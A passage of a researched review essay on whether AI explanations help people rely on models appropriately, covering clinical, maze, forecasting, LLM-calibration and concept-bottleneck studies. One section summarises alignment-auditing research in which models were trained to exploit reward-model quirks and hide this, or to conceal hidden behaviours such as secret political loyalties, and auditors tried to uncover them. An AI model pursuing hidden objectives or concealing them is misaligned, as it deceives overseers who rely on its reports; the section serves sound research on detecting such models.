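The apartment and review experiments used members of the public on low-stakes tasks. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested clinicians in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI for the first two cases and saw an AI's predictions for the next six. Researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well.

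Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which showed where on the X-ray the model was "looking". For a biased model, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy then changed as follows:

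| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps were meant to make the bias obvious, and Jabbour was surprised that they did not. Clinicians who saw the maps did better than those who did not, by 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.2 points with a biased one. If the maps had exposed the bias, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model. Most of the harm from the biased model came from reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

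A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's prediction, but doesn't explain why. To realise that the pneumonia model was using age as a shortcut, a clinician would have to notice that the highlighted area was bone and connect thin bone with old age. A sentence such as "predicts pneumonia in patients over 80" would have made those steps unnecessary, but the study did not test one. The study was also an online survey, and its participants were people who treat patients, not specialists in reading X-rays. The result is still awkward for regulators because, as Malcom and Smith note, the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to be explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning.

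Specialists have not clearly gained from image explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

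### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to rely on an AI, so these results need not mean that people are simply lazy or gullible about explanations. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes almost no effort, so an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

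Suppose a person earns 50 cents for a right answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always reveals the truth. Accepting the AI's answer earns 40 cents on average. Checking earns 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the person values the effort at less than 10 cents. If the AI were right 98% of the time, that limit would fall to one cent. People have less reason to check a more accurate AI, so they will catch its few remaining mistakes only if its explanations are easier to check.

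Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted routes reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They did not measurably reduce overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had also expected a benefit on mazes of 25 by 25 but did not find a clear one.

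Further experiments varied how much effort it took to read the explanation and how much people earned for being right. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up..."), people accepted more wrong answers than with a highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. When the part of the route beyond an illegal crossing turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents per correct maze, and accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher.

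Mazes are a favourable case for explanations, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. The central argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, so showing how the AI reasoned is not enough. Most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation; for example, no explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend.

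The two accounts can be compared with the results so far:

| Task | Explanation | Could it settle the answer? | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | open formula | no | less correction in three experiments |
| Income, reoffending | if-then rule | no | no detectable change |
| Lung and heart disease | heat map | no | little change |
| Beer reviews | highlighted words | only with the rest of the review | lower accuracy |
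| Book reviews | highlighted words | only with the rest of the review | higher accuracy |
| Law questions | short argument | only by working through the question | lower accuracy |
| Small mazes | highlighted route | yes | no detectable change |
| Large mazes | highlighted route | yes | fewer wrong answers accepted |

Verifiability distinguishes most of the failures from the clear success on large mazes, where the route let people check the answer. It does not explain the result on small mazes, where the route also proved the answer but people could find the exit almost as quickly without it. The effort an explanation saves does account for that result. It may also explain why highlights helped so little with reviews, since verifying them means reading the whole review, which is the task itself. Neither verifiability nor saved effort predicts that showing people the formula would make them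 worse at correcting prices. Explaining that also requires something like distraction.

An explanation that lets a person verify an AI's answer doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI reached it. For example, a legal route through a maze proves the exit correct even if the AI found it some other way. But showing that a model guesses from a patient's age requires a faithful explanation, because the person needs to know what produced the output.

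People can rely on an AI sensibly even when nobody can verify its answer. Fok distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. If a doctor would be right on 80% of similar cases and an AI is right on 95%, following the AI is a good strategy even when it turns out to be wrong. In such tasks, knowing the AI's record on similar cases may be more useful to her than its explanation for the current one.

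### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost anything, including a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such justifications affect people who use a model to answer factual questions. In a controlled experiment with 308 participants, they varied whether the model's answers included explanations, whether they included sources, and whether the explanations contradicted themselves.

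Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, as Bansal and colleagues had found with much simpler systems. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contained contradictions. Both results fit the idea that checking has to be possible and take little effort. Suppose a chatbot says that one river is longer than another, then gives lengths that imply the opposite. A reader can catch that without knowing anything about rivers, much as a maze player can see a route pass through a wall. A source takes more effort to check, but it does not depend on the model.

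Contradictions are a less dependable way for readers to catch mistakes than sources, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. Readers who treat consistency as a sign of truth will miss those errors. But sources only help readers who open the links and judge whether the pages support the answer.

### Reviewing the whole model

All these experiments asked people to catch mistakes one output at a time, often within seconds. Another approach is to examine the model itself before anyone uses it. A hundred hours of checking can then be worthwhile if the model will make a million decisions.

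In a well-known case cited by Bansal and colleagues, a readable model helped people notice a mistake. The model predicted deaths from pneumonia and was built so that people could see the effect of each feature separately. Medical experts who inspected it found that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This contradicts medical knowledge, so they suspected that the model had learned a misleading correlation. They could recognise that this part of the learned generalisation made no sense without verifying any single prediction.

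Researchers can investigate a large language model, even though nobody can read one in this way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Training on invented documents taught the model that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these preferences and for not revealing this. It then also exploited preferences left out of the further training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

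Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the training data, used unusual prompts to draw out revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can try to label. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not identify the objective.

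The exercise shows that skilled people can find a hidden aim in a system whose weights they cannot interpret directly. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access matters. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and only one team had neither, so the comparison cannot separate the value of examining the network from the value of reading its training data. All four teams also knew there was something concerning to find, whereas the auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is.

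Later studies replaced the human investigators with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent given the same hidden-objective problem solved it in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. A single success by a team or an agent is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

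*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and does not admit to it when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. Some tools that extracted useful evidence when tested separately did not make the investigator more successful. Tools for examining the inside of the network sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that worked only through conversation with the model, especially ones that generated a wide variety of prompts. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, the only team that failed was the one limited to conversation. The two results are hard to compare, though, because that team was human and had a few days, whereas the AI investigator had specialised prompting tools.

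Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were also easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. The 2025 exercise relied partly on such documents, so its hidden objective may have been easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

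## Do people trust and follow a model more when they can read it?

People generally say they want to know how an algorithm works, but in several experiments they followed its advice less once they knew. For *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) surveyed 450 operations management students, and 94.9% wanted an explanation of the procedure behind any algorithmic advice. In an experiment with the same class, students who received such an explanation followed the advice less often than those who received only the advice. The research grew out of work for an equipment manufacturer that had shown its planners how its new inventory software worked, expecting that they would then follow the software more.

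Whether this is a problem depends on how good the advice is. The usual goal is calibrated trust, which means that a person's confidence in a system matches how often it is right. Neither trust nor reliance is worth raising for its own sake. A planner who expects eight out of ten recommendations to be good has calibrated trust if eight out of ten are. If reading the formula led her to expect nine, she would trust the system more, but her trust would be less well calibrated.

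Earlier studies of explanations had mixed results. Haubitz and colleagues cite work in which explaining a music or shopping recommender raised people's confidence in it. In another study they cite, people accepted an art recommender's suggestions more often when it explained them, but did not trust it more in general. Most of this research concerned matters of taste, and much of it recorded what people thought of the advice but not whether they used it.

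### Stocking shops at Tapestry

In a field experiment at a fashion company, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) recorded how employees decided, in their ordinary work, how many of each product to send to each shop (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). The company was Tapestry, the New York group that owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an account from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

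For half of the decisions, these employees, called allocators, saw a recommendation from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that identified patterns in 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays. Allocators accepted the learned model's recommendations more often. With it, they also had fewer stockouts (shops running out of a product), sold more items and brought in more revenue. DeStefano and colleagues found this pattern when perceived uncertainty was high.

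They then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them allocators, and proposed two causes. One, which they call "overconfident troubleshooting", is that people reject a readable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process. Suppose a shop sold 6, 9 and 12 handbags in the last three weeks, and the formula gives these weeks weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It recommends 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 handbags. An allocator notices that sales are rising by three a week and that an average lags behind a rising trend, so she sends 15. Her reasoning is sensible, but three weeks of sales can easily rise by chance. If the learned model had recommended 10, she would not have seen a calculation that she could try to correct.

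The other cause is "social proofing". Respected colleagues had helped develop and test the learned model, and allocators who were unsure what to do took this as a reason to accept its recommendations. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the result to the combination of colleagues vouching for the model and nobody being able to examine its reasoning for flaws.

The experiment therefore compared two models that differed in readability, data and who had helped to build them, so it cannot show how much readability affected whether allocators followed them. An allocator who knows about next week's promotion is right to correct a formula that uses only past sales, and she can see the omission because the formula is readable. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing at a similar level, which answers the objection that allocators just followed the better one. But models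 with similar average performance can still fail on different decisions, and allocators may reasonably have expected the one with more data to perform better.

The evidence that allocators were overconfident is stronger than the evidence that readability made them so. Brown reports that where the models performed similarly, overruling the readable one led to worse results, so the corrections did more harm than good. The interviews support the proposed mechanism, but people don't always know why they rejected advice. The study is also not an established journal result. Georgetown University's page *Tim DeStefano* lists it only as a paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers.

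### Why a rational person might prefer an unreadable model

People may also follow an unreadable model more without being overconfident. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for disagreeing with an AI. Either the AI has detected something the person overlooked (an attention difference), or both have noticed the same thing but interpret it differently (a comprehension difference). People are more persuaded by attention differences, because they can accept that they missed something without conceding that their judgement is worse.

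Suppose a radiologist sees no sign of cancer on a scan and an AI recommends a cancer diagnosis. If she learns that it found a shadow she had missed, she puts the chance of cancer at 90%. If she learns that it saw the same shadow as she did and merely took it more seriously, she puts the chance at 40%. She diagnoses cancer when the chance is at least 50%, so a readable AI persuades her only when she has missed something. With an unreadable AI, she can't tell which situation she is in. If both are equally likely, the chance of cancer is

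0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%,

and she follows the AI every time. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. It depends on how she rates her own attention, which they call the attribution effect. A radiologist who thinks there is only a 10% chance that she missed something arrives at 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%, and she rejects the recommendation even when she has in fact missed a shadow.

The extra persuasion does not by itself make her more accurate. In the first case, she is right on 65% of these scans if she always follows the unreadable AI. With the readable AI, she is right on 90% of the scans where she missed a shadow and on 60% of the others, where she overrules it, which averages 75%. Someone who reasons perfectly and cares only about being right cannot do worse, on average, by seeing more, provided it takes no extra time or effort.

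Li and colleagues therefore add career concerns, the wish to look skilled, to show that unreadable AI can improve decisions. Highly skilled experts often keep to their own judgement, so less skilled ones may reject good advice in order to look skilled. If an unreadable AI persuades even the best experts more often, following it looks less like a sign of low skill, and the others become more willing to follow it too. Unreadable AI might also improve decisions because people who can't inspect its reasons will gather more evidence of their own, for example by ordering another test. These results are about idealised decision-makers, but they show that hiding the reasons helps only when it offsets some other problem.

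The theory also suggests another explanation for the Tapestry result. An allocator who disagrees with a three-week average can usually see the same three weeks of sales, so she knows that the disagreement is about interpretation. When she disagrees with a model that uses 16 weeks of data and a calendar of promotions, she may have overlooked something, so she has good reason to defer to the model more often than to the average, even if she judges her own ability accurately. This doesn't explain why overruling the average hurt sales, so overconfidence or career concerns may still have contributed.

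### The same advice with different explanations

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can keep the advice constant and change only what people know about its source. In the experiment with the operations management class, students chose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit. They received advice from a "greedy" algorithm, which ranks parts by value per kilogram and keeps adding the highest-ranked part that fits. The advice was the best possible in all 15 rounds, but students who knew how the algorithm worked followed the advice less than students who didn't.

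Their doubts may have been reasonable, because the greedy method can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the available parts are one 6 kg part worth 9 points and two 5 kg parts worth 7 points each. The algorithm takes the 6 kg part first because it offers the most points per kilogram, which leaves no room for either of the others. It scores 9 when 14 was possible. A student who understood the method could see this weakness but be unable to tell that it never affected the rounds she played.

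In a second experiment, Haubitz and colleagues had participants forecast demand for ten products and then revise their forecasts after seeing an algorithm's. Everyone saw the same algorithmic forecasts, but some participants learned that a simple method had produced them, some learned that a complex method had, and the rest learned nothing about the method. Explaining the simple method reduced people's use of the advice, and explaining the complex one increased it.

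*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version, puts more emphasis on whether a person thinks the method suits the task. It describes a "plateau curve", in which people use advice much less when the method seems too simple, but not significantly less when it seems too complex. In the 2021 version, participants rated the method's complexity only after making their final forecasts, so some who had ignored the advice may have justified doing so by calling the method too simple.

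A method can seem too simple and still be the right one. In the forecasting experiment, demand varied at random around a fixed average, so the peaks and dips on the chart contained no useful pattern. They may still have made people expect a more sophisticated method. The same group's *Keep It Mystic?* tested a simple forecasting algorithm that was optimal. Explaining the algorithm helped people understand it, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

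Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), separated explanations of why an algorithm works from explanations of how it works. Their 609 participants ran an imaginary bread shop, ordering loaves each day before knowing demand. In each of 30 rounds, most of them chose an order, saw an AI's recommendation, and then either adopted it or kept their own order. Demand was steady for some participants (450 to 550 loaves) and volatile for others (50 to 950). The table shows how often they adopted the recommendation.

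| What participants learned about the AI | Steady demand | Volatile demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it calculates, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside their own | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

(The paper prints 39.9% as the overall figure for step-by-step explanations, but its figures for steady and volatile demand average 37.9%.)

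Participants who saw both kinds of explanation adopted the advice clearly less often than those who saw only general information (p = 0.015). The drop for step-by-step explanations alone is less certain (p = 0.074). Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation leads people to believe they can improve on it, and call this "computational overconfidence". DeStefano and colleagues found something similar in their interviews. Here, neither better data nor respected colleagues can explain the difference between groups, because every group had the same algorithm. The belief was usually wrong, as only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI. Following its advice throughout would have raised profits by about 10% on average.

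Participants with AI advice reported less trust when demand was volatile, but followed the advice more often. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at 3.82 after volatile demand and 4.82 after steady demand, yet they adopted the advice 48.3% of the time when demand was volatile and 37.5% when it was steady. Volatile demand could fall anywhere between 50 and 950 loaves, so even the best order was usually well off, and good advice looked poor in hindsight. But following the advice raised profits by 27% when demand was volatile, compared with 3% when it was steady. Participants therefore relied on the AI more where it helped them more, which someone looking only at their trust ratings would have missed.

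Explanations don't always make people more sceptical. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors saw a computer's risk assessment for each job seeker and could override it. One group also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment. The paper concludes that explanations can introduce human biases by making people more confident about some options than others, regardless of the model's accuracy. People can also correct a readable model too little, as they did with unusual apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Those participants were lay people, while Tapestry's allocators judged their own company's products every day. People with firm opinions may be more ready to find fault with a formula.

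### Longer answers, more confidence

With language models, which justify their answers in prose, more explanation tends to raise users' confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer or, for trivia questions, to that answer being true. Users don't normally see this number. The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

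Steyvers and colleagues grouped the estimates into ranges and calculated

calibration error = sum over ranges of (share of estimates in the range) × |average confidence − share of answers right|.

If a user gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right and 18 of them are, she is 30 points too confident about those answers. If she gives another ten a 50% chance and five are right, her error on those is zero. Her calibration error is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 0 = 22.5 points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

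A user can be well calibrated without knowing which answers to doubt. Someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if the model is right 55% of the time, but she can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers therefore also calculated the AUC, here the chance that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
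|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the models had useful information about their own mistakes that readers could not get from the explanations. This is the more convincing of the two gaps. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people used to a more reliable chatbot would overestimate the models' accuracy, but that doesn't explain why they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

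In a further experiment, the model's wording expressed low, medium or high confidence, and its explanation was long, short or missing. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the answer came with a statement of certainty but no reasons. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

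This is less surprising given that the model chose an answer first and explained it only in response to a second request, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. It could have helped readers by exposing weak reasons, but most readers lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise them. Longer explanations also contained more arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. All three models are now several generations old, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed.

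Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's wording happened to match its confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In these cases, people's confidence in the model's answers was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

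### The case for readable models

Most of these experiments measure whether the immediate user follows the advice, but other people may need to read the model too. *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* considers software used in criminal cases to analyse DNA mixtures, recognise faces and predict reoffending. Like Rudin, it rejects the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability, and argues that black boxes predictably perform worse in such settings. Even if judges followed a readable score less often than an unreadable one, a defendant would still need to see the rule used against her to challenge it, and a post-hoc explanation might misreport that rule.

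Users may also benefit from understanding what kind of advice they are getting. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment in which 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations got at least one comprehension question about their algorithm wrong. From a further analysis using these answers, the paper concludes that understanding an algorithm is vital to synergy. Careful participants probably understood the algorithm better and also made better decisions, so this analysis can't prove that understanding improved decisions. The wrong answers do show that many people can receive advice without fully understanding what it means.

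Showing people results may persuade them to follow a model more reliably than showing them its calculations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara responded to software that recommended prices for clearance sales. IESE Business School reports that the company gave managers feedback on the revenue they had earned and made it easier to interpret. Afterwards, the managers who had overridden the software the most followed it more. Altintas and colleagues report that participants in the bread-shop experiment trusted the AI more when they saw its running profit beside their own. Adoption was only slightly higher than with general information, and the researchers recruited that group four months after the others, so the comparison is less secure.

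Little in these results suggests that a company must hide a good simple formula. Tapestry's allocators gave weight to whether respected colleagues were involved, and colleagues can help build a moving average as easily as a learned model. In the bread shop, telling people why the algorithm worked did not reduce adoption, although showing them the steps seemed to. A company could publish the formula for anyone who wants to check it, and show the people who have to decide the reason for using it and its past results.

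## Can people correct a model by changing what it has learned?

A planner who overrules a formula changes one order, and next week the formula makes the same mistake. If she can change the formula itself, she has to correct the mistake only once.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard example is the pneumonia model in which experts found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. It goes back to a large research project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system in the project learned if-then rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk.

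The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

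Neural networks were the most accurate systems in the project, but they had almost certainly also learned that asthma was protective. The researchers knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They used logistic regression instead, where asthma had a single negative weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

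Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which cover 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used an additive model, which gives every fact its own curve and adds up the values:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last fact) + ten terms for pairs of facts

The score is converted into a probability of death with the same formula as in the bicycle network. The age curve is flat at about −0.25 until age 50, then climbs to about 0.35 at 85. The asthma graph has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma is lower. A clinician can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

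Suppose an otherwise average patient with asthma has a score of −2.2 before the model counts her asthma, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The asthma graph subtracts 0.3, lowering her predicted risk to 7.6%. Deleting the graph returns the prediction to 10%, and redrawing the graph at +0.5 raises it to 15.4%. The records contain too few people with asthma who went without intensive care to determine the right value, so the editor has to supply it.

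The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for similar reasons. The 1990s project had missed both effects. Making the model readable sacrificed little or no accuracy, as its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. But Caruana and colleagues inspected the model themselves and did not test whether clinicians can find such flaws or redraw the graphs well.

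Test data can't show whether the edit is right either. They come from the same hospitals, so deleting the asthma graph would probably lower the measured accuracy. The unedited model correctly predicts who dies under existing care. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, but one that needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### Finding where a doctor and a model disagree

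Many teams never need to change what a model has learned. Ilievski and colleagues argue that matching outputs are enough while the partners agree. If a doctor and her software name different tumour types, she can overrule the software, but to correct it she has to find out where their reasoning differs. The software may have missed an irregular border that she saw, or both may have detected it but disagree about what it implies. She can tell which happened only if the software represents something that corresponds to "irregular border".

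A concept bottleneck model is designed to represent concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spur" on a knee X-ray. The version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) has two stages. The first takes an image and estimates a value for each concept. The second predicts the answer from those values alone. A user can change any value, and the model recalculates its answer.

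Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate this with a bird whose striped chest the model has missed. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the second stage separates Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows with the formula

score = 3 × striped chest + 2 × white throat − 2 × warm-coloured chest − 1.5,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means Savannah. Shown a Savannah sparrow, the model detects none of the three concepts. The score is −1.5, which gives Savannah a probability of 18%. A birdwatcher sees the stripes and changes that entry to 1. The score becomes 1.5 and the probability 82%.

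She has corrected the model's reading of one photograph. Both stages of the model are unchanged, so it will misclassify the next such bird if it again fails to detect the stripes. Deleting the asthma graph, by contrast, changes the prediction for every later patient with asthma.

Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On knee X-rays, their best versions graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. Accuracy rose substantially when they corrected the model's wrong concept values, but they simulated these corrections by copying the right values from the labelled data.

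### When a true correction makes things worse

Even simulated corrections introduce some errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening every concept labelled as present raised accuracy on a large image collection from 81.7% to 87.1%. For every 100 images, this corrected about 7.5 wrong answers but made about 2.2 right answers wrong.

The sparrow formula shows one way this can happen. If the model misses both the white throat and the warm-coloured chest of a Le Conte's sparrow, the two errors cancel, and the score of −1.5 gives the right species. If the birdwatcher then corrects only the throat, the score rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to Savannah. She has to correct the chest as well to get the right answer back.

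Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study cases where correcting some of a model's concepts raises its average error. They point out that a model may have hundreds of concepts, so a real user will check only a few. The harm was greater when the list of concepts left out something the answer depends on. Training a model to do well when every concept is correct did not reliably prevent harm when only some were correct. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error reduced the harm substantially.

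An incomplete list also encourages concept leakage, in which the entries carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the list omits tail length, which also helps separate the two species, and entries can take any value from 0 to 1. The network may learn to output 0.9 for striped birds with long tails and 0.6 for striped birds with short ones. A user who changes 0.6 to 1 only to confirm the stripes also changes what the second stage receives about the tail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this objection to the whole design. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 85%, the leakage is five percentage points.

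*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that leakage need not prevent correction. Several models designed to let extra information through respond to corrections as well as models with very little leakage, or better, if the corrections don't overwrite that information. Verghese and colleagues accept that leakage can be harmless but prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two proposed conditions don't guarantee that it is. Another option is to train the model to leak less. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained this way became steadily more accurate with each group of concepts corrected, again in simulation.

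A word may also mean something different to a user than it does in a model's training labels. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Bogani and colleagues note that a bird photographed from behind may therefore be labelled "striped breast". A user who truthfully reports that she sees no stripes would then be giving a model trained on these labels the wrong correction.

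### What happens when real people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology ten photographs each of skin lesions. The model diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Seven participants changed entries in the model's list of concepts, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered its diagnosis. The changes mostly left the list at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighs the concepts differently from the experts, which correcting an entry can't fix. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, but a group of 12 is too small to reveal a modest benefit.

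In another experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. Those who changed the model's concepts agreed with it more often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, so some of the extra agreement was misplaced.

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 identified the two sparrow species. Everyone judged ten items and received no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight.

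| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The three groups with a model did not differ significantly from one another overall in either study. Seeing the concepts did help with the emails that the model misclassified, which people judged correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

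People mostly made changes in the right places. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use them.

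That conclusion depends on excluding inactive participants from only one group, which probably removes some people who weren't trying but leaves similar people in the other. Bogani and colleagues fairly reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails, but a result this close to the threshold needs repeating.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored pieces of training images, called prototypes. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. In a network that classifies birds, a user may find a prototype that shows the background instead of the bird. The user can easily set its weight to zero, but this lowers accuracy because the other weights were tuned to work alongside it. Retraining the network can take days.

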